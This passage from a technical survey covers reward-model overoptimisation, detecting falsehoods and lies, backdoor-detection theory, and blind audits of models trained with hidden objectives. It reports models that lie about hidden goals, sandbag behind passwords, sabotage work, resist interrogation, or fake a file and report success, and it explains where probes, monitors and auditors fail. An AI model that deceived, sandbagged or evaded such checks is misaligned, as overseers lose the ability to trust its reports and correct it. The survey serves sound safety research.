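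This is the smoothness condition, with the data as the base distribution. In smoothed online learning, however, the learner receives the correct label after each prediction, so its regret can grow only logarithmically in 1/σ. If a reward model gets no new labels during optimization, its errors go uncorrected and the full factor of 1/σ remains. Unlike an online learner, developers can choose σ.

Best-of-N sampling, for example, draws N responses from the original model and outputs the one with the highest learned reward. It can output a response y only if y is among the N draws, so it makes y at most N times as likely as under the original model, and σ is 1/N. If a response makes up 0.1% of the original model's outputs and has the highest learned reward, best-of-N will output it 9.5% of the time with N = 100, 63% with N = 1,000 and over 99% with N = 5,000. A small N is safer but can miss better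 responses. If an excellent response makes up 0.01% of the original model's outputs, a sample of 100 will contain it only about 1% of the time.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this trade-off. They use the root-mean-square error, which we can call ε₂, and define the coverage C of a good comparison policy π* as the average of π*(y)/D(y) over responses drawn from π*. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the regret of best-of-N is at most

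C/N + √(Nε₂²).

As N grows, the first term falls because the sample is more likely to contain a good response, and the second rises because the sample is also more likely to contain an overrated one. With the best choice of N and a modest C, the regret is of order ε₂^(2/3), and in some cases best-of-N can do no better.

They also prove that, for any C of at least 16 that the original model allows, no method can guarantee regret below ¼√(Cε₂²). This bound is 0.025 when C = 100 and the error ε₂ is 0.01.

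### Penalties for leaving the original policy

RLHF usually discourages large changes by a penalty instead of a strict limit. The most common penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/D(y)) over the new policy's responses. The policy that maximizes the learned reward minus this penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

D(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where r is the learned reward. Suppose that every response except the bad one is worth 0.5 and that the reward model is right about all of these. With β = 0.1, the policy gives the bad response 13% of the time. With β = 0.05, it does so 96% of the time.

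A small KL divergence also doesn't guarantee a small density ratio. A policy can raise the probability of a response from one in a billion to 10%, a factor of 100 million, with a KL divergence of only about 1.75. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, bound the regret of RLHF by the root-mean-square error times the largest density ratio of any policy within a given KL divergence. They point out that this ratio is finite but can be exponentially large.

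A chi-squared penalty controls the ratio better. It is β times half the average of (π(y)/D(y) − 1)² over the data, and the best policy then gives y probability

D(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio now grows linearly with r/β instead of exponentially. In the same example, the policy gives the bad response 0.6% of the time with β = 0.1 and 1.1% with β = 0.05. The same β is not equally strict for both penalties, but halving it less than doubles the risk here, whereas with the KL penalty it multiplied the risk by seven.

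Huang and colleagues give a sampling method based on the chi-squared penalty whose regret is at most of order √(Cε₂²), which matches their lower bound up to a constant. Its guarantee does not get worse as N grows. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) applies the same kind of penalty during training and also bounds regret by the coverage of the comparison policy. With a KL penalty, no choice of β achieves this guarantee in every case. However, choosing the best β for the chi-squared penalty requires knowing C and ε₂, and developers usually know neither.

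A penalty can also fail if it does not apply to the responses that matter. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model, so it limits the policy only on responses in the data. Song and colleagues describe a case with three responses, one of which the original model never gives. A policy can fit the data on the other two almost perfectly and still give the third. Its KL divergence from the original model is infinite, so its score on their objective is minus infinity, however good or bad that response is. RLHF avoids this if the reward model's outputs are bounded, because it computes the penalty on the new policy's own responses.

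### Coverage and fresh labels

The largest density ratio can overstate the danger, since it may come from a response the new policy almost never gives. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the expected error by the root-mean-square error in the data times the root-mean-square density ratio. If a policy gives the bad response in the 0.1% example 10% of the time, and the others in their original proportions, this bound is 0.104 and the actual expected error is 0.1. Tang and colleagues also separate changes in prompts from changes in responses. The two factors multiply, so a factor of 3 for prompts and 4 for responses gives a total of at most 12.

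Density ratios can be enormous for long responses. If a policy makes each of 200 tokens 10% more likely, the whole response becomes about 190 million (1.1²⁰⁰) times as likely. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) notes that ratios for single states and actions can be exponentially smaller than those for whole trajectories. That helps when many trajectories pass through the same state, but not when the state is the entire text so far, because the probability of reaching that state is already a product over all the earlier tokens.

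Coverage of good responses also matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that if the best policy takes actions missing from the data, no method that uses only those data can guarantee improving on the policy that produced them. Block and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that training a model to predict the next token tends to give it good coverage of high-quality responses. Such coverage makes good responses easier to find, but it does not stop a reward model from overrating bad ones.

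A model can lose good coverage during training. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which the original model gives the best response at least one time in six. A standard training method makes this response exponentially unlikely before its probability recovers, although the expected reward rises throughout. This happens even though the method uses the true reward and exact gradients, and a KL penalty towards the original model does not prevent it. Regularly resetting the penalty's reference point to the current policy helps.

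Their analysis takes the reward as given. When the reward is learned, resets also loosen the limit on the density ratio. If each of ten rounds may double the probability of a response, the final policy can make it 1,024 times as likely as in the original data, and the bound on the reward model's error grows by the same factor.

New labels on the current policy's responses can make up for this. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO on a fixed data set with a version that collects new comparisons after each update. If the batches are large enough, each update brings the policy closer to the target, so the next batch covers the target better. The version that collects new comparisons needs on the order of C ln(1/ε) of them to reach an error of ε, where C is a suitable measure of coverage. Any method that uses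 only comparisons of the original model's responses needs on the order of C/ε² in the worst case. For ε = 0.01, this is about 2,000 times as many, ignoring constants.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies how to allocate a limited number of true labels to repair a reward model before optimization, and finds that the distribution of the labelled responses governs the regret. The new labels also have to be accurate. Kim and colleagues assume that the target policy is realizable and that the comparisons follow the true preferences, with random errors of a known form. They also note that repeated training on labels from the same AI annotator can lead to overfitting.

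## Recognising false statements after seeing only true ones

Fresh labels can correct a reward model, but people have to supply them. A plan that requires less human work would be to train a detector only on statements already accepted as true and use it to find falsehoods in a language model's output. Karbasi and colleagues proved that such a detector can succeed in the limit exactly when a learner could identify the whole set of true statements from the same examples. If the detector is also given false statements labelled as false, it can always succeed.

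### The detection game

The adversary picks the set K of true statements from a countable list of candidates, each of which is one way the truth might be. It also picks an enumeration of K and a set G of outputs that a model can produce. G can be any set of strings, whether or not it is on the list. In each round, the detector sees the next member of K in the enumeration and may ask finitely many questions about whether a given string belongs to a given candidate or to G. It then answers whether G lies inside K, and gets no feedback. The detector succeeds if all its answers are correct from some round onwards.

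In their example, each candidate is the set of multiples of some number. Suppose the target is the even numbers and the first examples are 12 and 8. A detector can compute the greatest common divisor of the examples, 4, and check whether the model's outputs are multiples of 4. If the model produces the multiples of 6, the detector will at first wrongly count 6 as false. When the adversary shows 10, the greatest common divisor drops to 2 and the error disappears.

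A detector does exist for this collection, although Karbasi and colleagues state otherwise. The collection satisfies Angluin's tell-tale condition, so detection is possible by their own theorem. This case also follows from a more general result in Stephan and Ventsov's *Learning algebraic structures from text* (2001), which proves that a learner can learn the ideals of a computable ring from members alone exactly when the ring has no endless chain of ever larger ideals. The ideals of the integers are the sets of multiples, and they form no such chain.

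No detector succeeds on Gold's collection, which consists of the sets Lₙ = {1, …, n} and the set L∞ of all positive integers. A model that can produce every positive integer produces falsehoods if the target is any of the finite sets, but none if the target is L∞. The adversary shows 1 until the detector reports a falsehood, then shows 2 until it does so again, and so on. If every stage ends, the target is L∞ and the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms. If some stage never ends, the target is finite and the detector has stopped reporting falsehoods, although the model can still produce them. This holds even if the detector knows exactly what the model can produce, so better access to the model would not help.

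### Why detection is as hard as identification

One half of the proof turns an identifier into a detector. In round t, the detector takes the identifier's current guess and checks the first t strings of the domain. It reports a falsehood if any of them is in G but not in the guess. Once the identifier has settled on K, the detector raises no more false alarms, and if G contains a false string, the detector reports it as soon as the check reaches that string.

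The other half turns a detector into an identifier. In round t, the identifier does the following:

1. It keeps those of the first t candidates that contain every example so far.
2. It runs a copy of the detector on each of them, as though that candidate were the model's output set.
3. It names the first candidate in which the detector finds no falsehoods.

The identifier eventually rules out every candidate listed before the target. If a candidate lacks some member of the target, the identifier rules it out when that member appears. Otherwise the candidate contains the whole target and some false strings, so the detector must eventually reject it. The detector must also eventually accept the target. Once all of this has happened, the identifier outputs the target in every round.

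The attempted reduction from identification to safe generation failed partly because it needed a single time by which infinitely many comparisons were all correct. This proof involves only the target and the finitely many candidates before it, so after some round, none of them causes an error.

### What labelled falsehoods add

Now suppose that the adversary must eventually show every string in the domain, labelled as true or false. Karbasi and colleagues' detector reports a falsehood if the model can produce any string that has appeared with the label "false". It never flags a truthful model, and it flags any other model once one of that model's false outputs has appeared. Gold's method for labelled data, which identifies the target first, would also work, but this rule is simpler because it doesn't use the list of candidates or the true statements.

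The rule needs labels that cover the falsehoods the model produces. If no string of a certain kind is labelled, a model whose false outputs are all of that kind will pass.

The label also has to be attached to a particular statement. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies learners who see pairs of strings and know only that exactly one string in each pair belongs to the target. Suppose that either the even numbers or the odd numbers are true. A single true statement would show which, but the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, … fit both possibilities. No detector could tell from these pairs whether a model that produces the even numbers is entirely right or entirely wrong. Li and colleagues proved that, on error-free data, such pairs allow a learner to identify strictly fewer collections than true examples do.

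Errors in the data can reverse this order. Suppose every string but one is true. If a stream of true statements may contain one error, it can list every string, and a learner then cannot tell which one is false. In a stream of pairs, every correct pair contains the false string, so a learner can find it despite any finite number of incorrect pairs.

Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether detection can still work when some labels are wrong. Their own rule does not, because if a true statement is labelled "false" even once, the detector will permanently flag every model that can produce that statement.

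### Random examples

Karbasi and colleagues remark, without proof, that their results also hold for randomly generated data. We can use the equivalence to show that this is correct, provided the detector must work for every distribution on the target. A detector that works on every enumeration also works with probability 1 on i.i.d. draws whose support is the target. Conversely, the three steps above turn a detector for i.i.d. data into an identifier for i.i.d. data, and Angluin showed in 1988 that such an identifier exists only for collections that satisfy the tell-tale condition.

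A weaker requirement is that the probability of a wrong answer goes to zero as the number of draws n grows. Kalavasis and colleagues ruled this out for identification. If a learner's error probability always converged to a value below one half, one could split the data into batches, run the learner on each and take a majority vote. The probability of error would then fall so fast that, with probability 1, the vote would be wrong only finitely many times, which contradicts a strengthened form of Angluin's theorem. The same limit applies to detectors, because the identifier built from a detector fails with probability at most the sum of finitely many of the detector's error probabilities.

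Random order therefore makes no difference here, whereas labels do. They also make it possible to calculate how fast a detector succeeds. If the model's false outputs make up a fraction q of an i.i.d. labelled stream, the chance of missing all of them in n draws is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 0.1%, this probability is about 5% after 3,000 draws and 1 in 22,000 after 10,000. Limiting the distribution would help even without labels. Kapur and Bilardi assumed lower bounds on probabilities, which make suitable families of sets identifiable and so make detection possible.

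### Few falsehoods instead of none

An obvious objection is that the theorem sets the wrong standard. It is about whether a model can produce even one false string, which we already know real language models can do. A detector could be very useful if it caught most falsehoods, or identified models that produce many of them.

Karbasi and colleagues suggest that a detector decide only whether the density of falsehoods exceeds some threshold c above zero, and they leave open whether this is possible. The answer depends on how we measure density. If we measure it along a fixed list of the model's outputs, every detector still fails on Gold's collection. For the model that can produce every positive integer, the density of falsehoods is 1 if the target is finite and 0 if it is L∞, so the adversary's strategy works as before.

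The obstacle disappears if we instead weight each output by how often the model produces it. Let Q(x) be the probability that the model produces x, and suppose the detector can look up this value. The detector adds up Q(x) over the distinct true statements it has seen and subtracts the total from 1. As the adversary lists more of the target, the remainder falls towards the model's rate of falsehoods and never drops below it. The detector reports a rate of at least c as long as the remainder is at least c. In the limit, this gives the right answer for every collection and every c above zero, without any labelled falsehoods.

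For example, suppose the model produces each number k with probability 2⁻ᵏ and c is 1%. Once the detector has seen the numbers from 1 to 6, the remainder is 1/64, or about 1.6%. If 7 also appears, the remainder falls to 0.8% and the detector clears the model.

Karbasi and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they conclude that expert feedback, particularly negative examples, is "critical and fundamentally necessary" for detection. The conclusion holds for a detector that must exclude every falsehood, on collections that no learner can identify. But the alternative detector would be useless for a real language model, because it treats every statement it has not seen as false. It could clear a model only after seeing true statements that account for more than 99% of the model's output. A practical detector has to generalise to new statements from limited data, and neither result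 shows how well it can do that.

In generation, too, whether a learner succeeds depends on the error rate allowed. According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, for every error rate β above zero there is a collection from which a learner can generate with an error rate of β but no lower.

### From false statements to lies

A model that repeats an error from its training data says something false without lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. Many researchers choose a simpler target, statements that the model believes to be false. Smith and colleagues take the practical view that a model believes something to the extent that assuming it does helps us predict its behaviour.

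We could adapt the detection game by letting K contain the statements that a given model believes in a given context. The proofs would still hold, and labelled lies would help just as labelled falsehoods do. However, lies are harder to label. An expert can label a falsehood by checking the facts, but to label a lie they must know what the model believes, and the text alone may not show this. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one has been trained to have it, so its denial is a lie while the other model's is honest.

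Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned only a reflex. Role-play raises similar doubts. In one scenario from MASK, a test of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent reporting to the President on a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but its reply also described the agent's posture and voice, as a story would. MASK would count this as dishonest, although the model may have been writing fiction.

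A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, and concluded that its belief about its identity had probably changed. This is a problem for a common way of labelling lies, which assumes that the model's belief stays the same when the prompt changes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), for example, uses transcripts from a data set called Liars' Bench, where a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right.

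### Training and testing deception detectors

Many deception detectors are probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested probes and other detectors on models they had trained to hide something. They surveyed seven families of such models from earlier work and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They therefore trained 13 of their own and checked the beliefs in the models' written reasoning. One of these models reasoned that the user was female and chose feminine forms when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

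The detectors did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. For the three detectors that used activations or output probabilities, median balanced accuracy (0.5 is chance) fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. They call this problem circular because testers need some way to detect a lie before they can show that a model is lying, so they can't include lies that nobody can detect. They also corrected an error in an earlier study of probes, and the share of lies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%.

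Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided most of this labelling problem by training on statements that contradict something earlier in the same transcript, such as the result of a tool call, so the label does not depend on which model produced the text. Their data set has 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, and they estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. To check an agent as it works, they insert a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" after each step, supply the answers "No" and "Yes", and compare the probe's scores for the two.

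They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. On a test in which agents secretly pursued a second task, their best probe reached 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. On models trained to have hidden goals, probes reached up to 99.7%, including in the setting where Cooney and colleagues had found them ineffective. The probes were trained mainly on contradictions within a transcript, so these results are good evidence that a probe can generalise from falsehoods that are easy to label to some that are not. But the hidden-goal labels are reliable only if training gave the models the intended beliefs, and most of the transcripts used to train the probes were artificial.

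How far a probe generalises seems to depend on the variety of its training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 simpler probes and found that choosing the best single one raised AUROC by only 0.032, while matching a probe to each type of deception could raise it by 0.108. Label quality also matters. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that when language models supplied the test labels, detectors based on language models looked more accurate than they were. It also reports that errors in training labels made supervised detectors worse.

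Another approach is to compare what an agent reports with what it did. In one test from *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), an agent could not forward an unreadable return label, so it wrote a text file with the same name, sent that, and reported success. Zhang, Yan and colleagues labelled reports by whether they misled the user, regardless of what the agent intended, and trained probes on these labels. If false reports are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged reports are false alarms. For example, if 1% of 10,000 reports contain false claims, and a probe catches 57% of them with a false-alarm rate of 2%, it would flag about 255 reports, of which only 57 would contain false claims.

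Whether that is good enough depends on the detector's purpose. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that detectors will be one useful tool among several for auditing models, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, for example that there is at least a 95% chance that it does not believe it has a certain goal. Reviewers could use the probe in this example to decide where to look first, which would fit the weak hope. But it would miss 43 of the 100 false reports, so it could not support the confident claims that the strong hope requires.

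## Recognising a model that misbehaves only on rare inputs

A probe has to learn from examples of the behaviour it should catch, but if a model misbehaves on only one input in a million, testers may never see an example. Security researchers study a similar problem with backdoors, which are changes to a model that make it behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers, and almost normally otherwise. Christiano and colleagues worked out when a defender can recognise a trigger as the model receives it. Whether this is possible depends mostly on who chooses the trigger and when they choose it.

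### The backdoor game

The game uses functions that answer 0 or 1 and belong to a known class F. It has five moves:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution D over inputs and a clean function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker picks an altered function f* from F. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
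4. A coin toss decides what the defender receives, which is either f with a fresh random input from D or f* with x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects the input.

The defender can read the full description of the function they receive and run it on any number of random inputs from D, but never sees the other function. They should accept the clean function and reject the altered one. If f* breaks the rules in move 3, the defender cannot lose when they receive it. The defender's confidence is the probability of winning that they can guarantee against every attacker. Guessing gives a confidence of one half.

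### Why the trigger has to be random

Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs, and F contains the functions that answer 1 on exactly one input. The clean function f answers 1 only on input a. The random trigger will almost certainly be some other input, where f answers 0, so the backdoored function f* has to answer 1 there. Only one function in F does this, and it differs from f on just two inputs. The defender can still catch it by rejecting any input on which the function answers 1, a rule that fails about once in a million games.

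If the attacker picks the trigger instead, they can choose a at random, make it the trigger, and let f* answer 1 only on another random input b. In both cases the defender sees a function that answers 1 on one random input, along with an unrelated input on which that function almost certainly answers 0. So no method can do noticeably better than guessing, however much computing power the defender has, even though F has VC dimension 1 and is therefore very easy to learn.

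The defender needs a trigger that is independent of the clean function f, not just random. If x* is drawn at random before the attacker picks f, the attacker can choose the f that outputs 1 only on x* and use the same strategy.

In Gold's setting, replacing the adversary's list with random draws did not help the learner when the distribution was arbitrary. Here the attacker also chooses the distribution, but with one independent draw the defender goes from guessing to near certainty.

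### Predicting the clean answer

For a general class of functions, the defender can try to predict the clean function's output on the given input. If the function they received gives a different output, they should suspect a trigger.

Let d be the VC dimension of F. David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth proved that a learner who sees m − 1 random examples labelled by any f in F can predict f's answer on the next random input with error probability at most d/m. A defender who has received f can apply this result directly.

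A defender who has received f* gets examples labelled by f*, so some labels may be wrong. Each example has an altered label with probability at most ε, so the sample contains at least one altered label with probability at most (m − 1)ε. If it contains none, the defender has exactly the examples that f would have produced. The trigger x* is a random draw from D, independent of f, so it is then like any other random test input. The defender's prediction of f(x*) is therefore wrong with probability at most d/m, and a correct prediction exposes the altered answer. An attacker who could choose the trigger would look for an input on which this prediction fails.

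A larger sample makes the defender's prediction more accurate but is more likely to contain an altered label. Christiano and colleagues set the sample size m to about 1/(5ε), so that at most one sample in five contains an altered label. A single prediction is still too unreliable, so the defender repeats the procedure r times with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

Suppose d = 1,000 and ε is one in a million. Each prediction then uses 200,000 examples, and d/m is 0.5%. With 2,000 votes, the chances of failure are as follows.

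| What the defender receives | What goes wrong | Probability at most |
|---|---|---|
| Clean function, random input | At least half the predictions are wrong | 2d/m = 1% |
| Altered function, trigger | At least a quarter of the predictions would be wrong even with clean labels | 4d/m = 2% |
| Altered function, trigger | At least a quarter of the samples contain an altered label | e^(−r/200) ≈ 0.005% |

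The first two bounds follow from averages. If 0.5% of predictions are wrong on average, at least half of them must each be wrong no more than 1% of the time. Extra votes don't improve these bounds, because every vote concerns the same input and some inputs may be hard to predict from any sample. But altered labels appear independently in each sample, so enough extra votes make the last probability as small as we like.

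The coin toss makes the two cases equally likely, so the defender loses about 1.5% of games at most. In general the confidence is at least

1 − 15dε,

which here is 98.5%. The defender needs 400 million examples in total to achieve it.

No defender can guarantee more than 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, or 99.95% in this example. To show this, Christiano and colleagues take d inputs that F can label in every possible way. The attacker gives 999 of them a probability of one in a million each and puts the remaining probability on the last. If the clean labels of the 999 rare inputs are random, they look just as random after one is flipped. A rare input turns up about 0.1% of the time, and the defender can then only guess, losing half of those games. The best possible confidence is therefore 1 minus a constant times dε, where the constant is between about ½ and 15.

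### How rare the misbehaviour has to be

If d were a million and ε still one in a million, the upper limit would be one half, and the defender could do no better than guess. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion article from the Alignment Research Center, notes that the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its parameter count. For a network with a billion parameters, the formula gives 98.5% confidence only if ε is at most one in a trillion.

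ARC argues that ε is probably small enough in the case that matters for alignment. If ε were large compared with 1/d, the model would misbehave often during training, and training would remove the behaviour. This assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters. But the argument only rules out values of ε well above 1/d, and a useful guarantee needs ε well below 1/d. With d training examples and ε = 1/d, there is a 37% chance that the misbehaviour never appears in training, yet the theorem guarantees almost no improvement over guessing. ARC also points out that bounds based on the VC dimension are notoriously weak for neural networks. Since the defender's method relies on learning, it should work better than the formula suggests wherever learning works better than these bounds predict.

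Christiano and colleagues analyse another method that needs only one prediction. The defender picks a function at random from F, strongly favouring functions that agree with the received one on most inputs, and checks its answer on the suspicious input. Because f and f* are so similar, the defender would pick almost the same functions whichever of them they had received. The guarantee is worse by only a logarithmic factor. In practice, slightly perturbing a network's parameters might approximate this method, and would take much less computation than training thousands of new networks.

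### Limited computation and the depth of a decision tree

The voting method takes exponential time in its exact form. A defender can replace the predictor with any efficient PAC learner, so every class that is efficient to learn is also efficient to defend if ε is small enough. The reverse is false for a suitable collection of random functions, any two of which disagree on about half of all inputs. No efficient learner can learn such a class, but the attacker can't find a valid f* in it, so a defender who always accepts will win. Efficient defence is impossible for general circuits under standard cryptographic assumptions.

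Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is easier than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, and each result determines which bit it checks next, until it reaches a leaf that gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a random input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the number of different bits checked on the way. The defender rejects the suspicious input if the leaf it reaches is too deep.

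If trees have at most 1,000 leaves, ε is one in ten billion and the defender wants 99% confidence, the defender rejects any input that reaches depth 17 or more. A random input has at most a 1 in 131,072 chance of reaching any particular leaf at that depth or deeper. There are at most 1,000 such leaves, so the defender wrongly rejects a clean input less than 0.8% of the time.

To see why the trigger reaches a deep leaf, let k be its depth in f and k* its depth in f*. Any input that follows the trigger's path in both trees gets the same two answers as the trigger, so f and f* disagree on it. The two paths fix at most k + k* bits, which means that such inputs make up at least 2^(−(k + k*)) of the total. Since f and f* disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs,

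2^(−(k + k*)) ≤ ε,

and k + k* must be at least 34. The trigger is a random input as far as f is concerned, so more than 99% of the time k is at most 16. Then k* is at least 18, and the defender rejects the trigger.

This check needs no samples and takes about as long as running the tree once. But it works only if misbehaviour is much rarer than the vote requires, and it would give no guarantee for trees of this size when ε is one in a million. It also relies on inputs being uniformly distributed. If the first 20 bits were almost always 1, a path that checked all of them would be deep but common, and the defender would reject most ordinary inputs.

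Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it works by examining how the function computes its answer. They know of few other mechanistic defences, and describe a case in which a similar check on logical formulas fails.

### Where the analogy with deceptive alignment fails

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment. In the talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) explained that current training methods optimise average performance on the training distribution but give no good worst-case guarantees. In the analogy, D is the training distribution, f is a fully cooperative model, and f* is a model that behaves well unless it sees signs that training is over. The trigger is an input that contains such signs. The attacker stands for the training process itself, since nobody plants this backdoor.

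The analogy fails because the defence relies on the trigger being chosen at random, which nothing guarantees. As ARC points out, the trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning about whether it is still in training.

We can extend the voting proof to see how much this matters. Suppose the trigger comes from a distribution that is σ-smooth relative to D, so that no event is more than 1/σ times as likely as in training. The 2% in the table then becomes 2%/σ. With σ = 0.1, the confidence falls from 98.5% to 89.5%, and with σ = 0.01 the bound is useless. An input that mentions events from after training might have zero probability under D, in which case no σ above zero applies.

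The vote could also fail because it trains new models on the suspicious model's answers. A similar learning process produced the deceptive model, so the new models could develop the same behaviour. ARC adds that other ways of favouring simple or "normal" functions may fail too, since they might favour a model that reasons about its goals over a less general one. A mechanistic defence may be more promising. If the defender could identify the internal process by which a model concludes that it is no longer in training, they could check for that process on each new input, much as they check the depth of a leaf.

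The analogy also leaves out that an AI developer can observe the whole training process, including the data, whereas the impossibility result for circuits assumes that the defender sees only the finished function. ARC suggests that this extra information might make detection feasible even under otherwise worst-case assumptions. It proposes new versions of the game in which the defender sees a record of the attacker's computation, the attacker has limited computing power, or the clean function has to come from training on a data set. In another version, the attacker may choose the trigger, but only from inputs with a property that takes a lot of computation to check.

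Whether a defender can learn to recognise a backdoor's triggers can depend heavily on how the backdoor got into the model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a defender can learn the rule defining the triggers if that rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples and the defender has as many labelled examples as the attacker used. This is consistent with the result for circuits, where the attacker chooses the function directly. But a defender facing deceptive alignment would first have to obtain labelled triggers, and finding even one may be the main problem.

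### Blind audits for hidden objectives

Developers also want to know whether a model is safe before anyone gives it a suspicious input, which is harder in theory. A 2022 result by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues implies that, under worst-case assumptions, no efficient test can always tell a backdoored model from a clean one without such an input. Ordinary backdoors can be much easier to find. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that uses only a model's weights and identified the exact trigger word in all 14 ordinary cases. An attacker who knew the test could defeat it without any trade-off, which illustrates why Christiano and colleagues assume the attacker knows the defender's method.

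In an audit, researchers search a whole model for problems by any available means. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing as one of the company's three approaches, along with fixed tests and monitoring. To test whether audits work, researchers run them blind. One group trains a model to have a hidden objective, and another group tries to discover it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such an audit in 2025. They trained a model to exploit systematic errors in the reward models used for RLHF and to conceal that it was doing so, then asked four teams with different kinds of access to the model to find its objective. Three teams found it. The model showed its habits in ordinary answers, for example by recommending films for no reason. The teams had to work out what these habits had in common, whereas the defender in the backdoor game has to judge a single rare input.

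AI agents can repeat an audit without remembering the answer, which human teams can't do. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), a single agent solved the same audit 13% of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents solved it 42% of the time. Tools for searching the training data and examining the model's internal features were key to success, which supports ARC's suggestion that a defender should use information about training. However, Anthropic had used this audit to develop the agents, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

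Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, recreated the audited model from a different base model. After they trained it to resist questioning, automated interrogation almost never made it reveal its objective, even when the questioner already knew the objective. One internal feature was active when the model added an unnecessary decimal place, recommended a film or quoted a country's population, which suggested that these behaviours had a common cause. They did not run a blind audit, so they could not tell whether this clue would have led an auditor to the objective.

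How a model acquired its hidden behaviour strongly affects how often an auditor can identify it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an AI auditor on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, allowing ten guesses per model. With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. With the same tool, the auditor succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received one form of training against confession. The tool's advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and had received the stronger form of such training. A success rate from one group of test models is therefore weak evidence about a model with a different training history.

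### False alarms and evidence lost in averages

An audit can also fail by flagging harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by including harmless decoys, which Marks and colleagues' audit did not. Sandbagging means hiding a capability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three had only harmless quirks, such as using double negatives. After up to 160 person-hours, the auditors had flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbagging models. They classified one of the five models correctly, fewer than the three they would have got right by calling every model harmless.

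In a second phase, the auditors could train the models, and they got two out of five right. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. Removing the behaviour may be enough for a developer who only wants to know what a model can do. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with passwords may be easier to fix than models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

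Labelled harmless examples help reduce false alarms, much as labelled non-members help in Gold's model. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained AI auditors on models with planted behaviours. Under their first reward schemes, the auditors learned to invent alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established. Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, but they also had to include models with nothing planted to keep false alarms rare. With this training, a small model matched a much larger one on their overall measure of auditing.

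In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a shortened version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor identified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone exposed only one saboteur. It had found clear sabotage by the other two and usually flagged it in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it summarised and averaged the results from about 2,100 conversations. The researcher recovered the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

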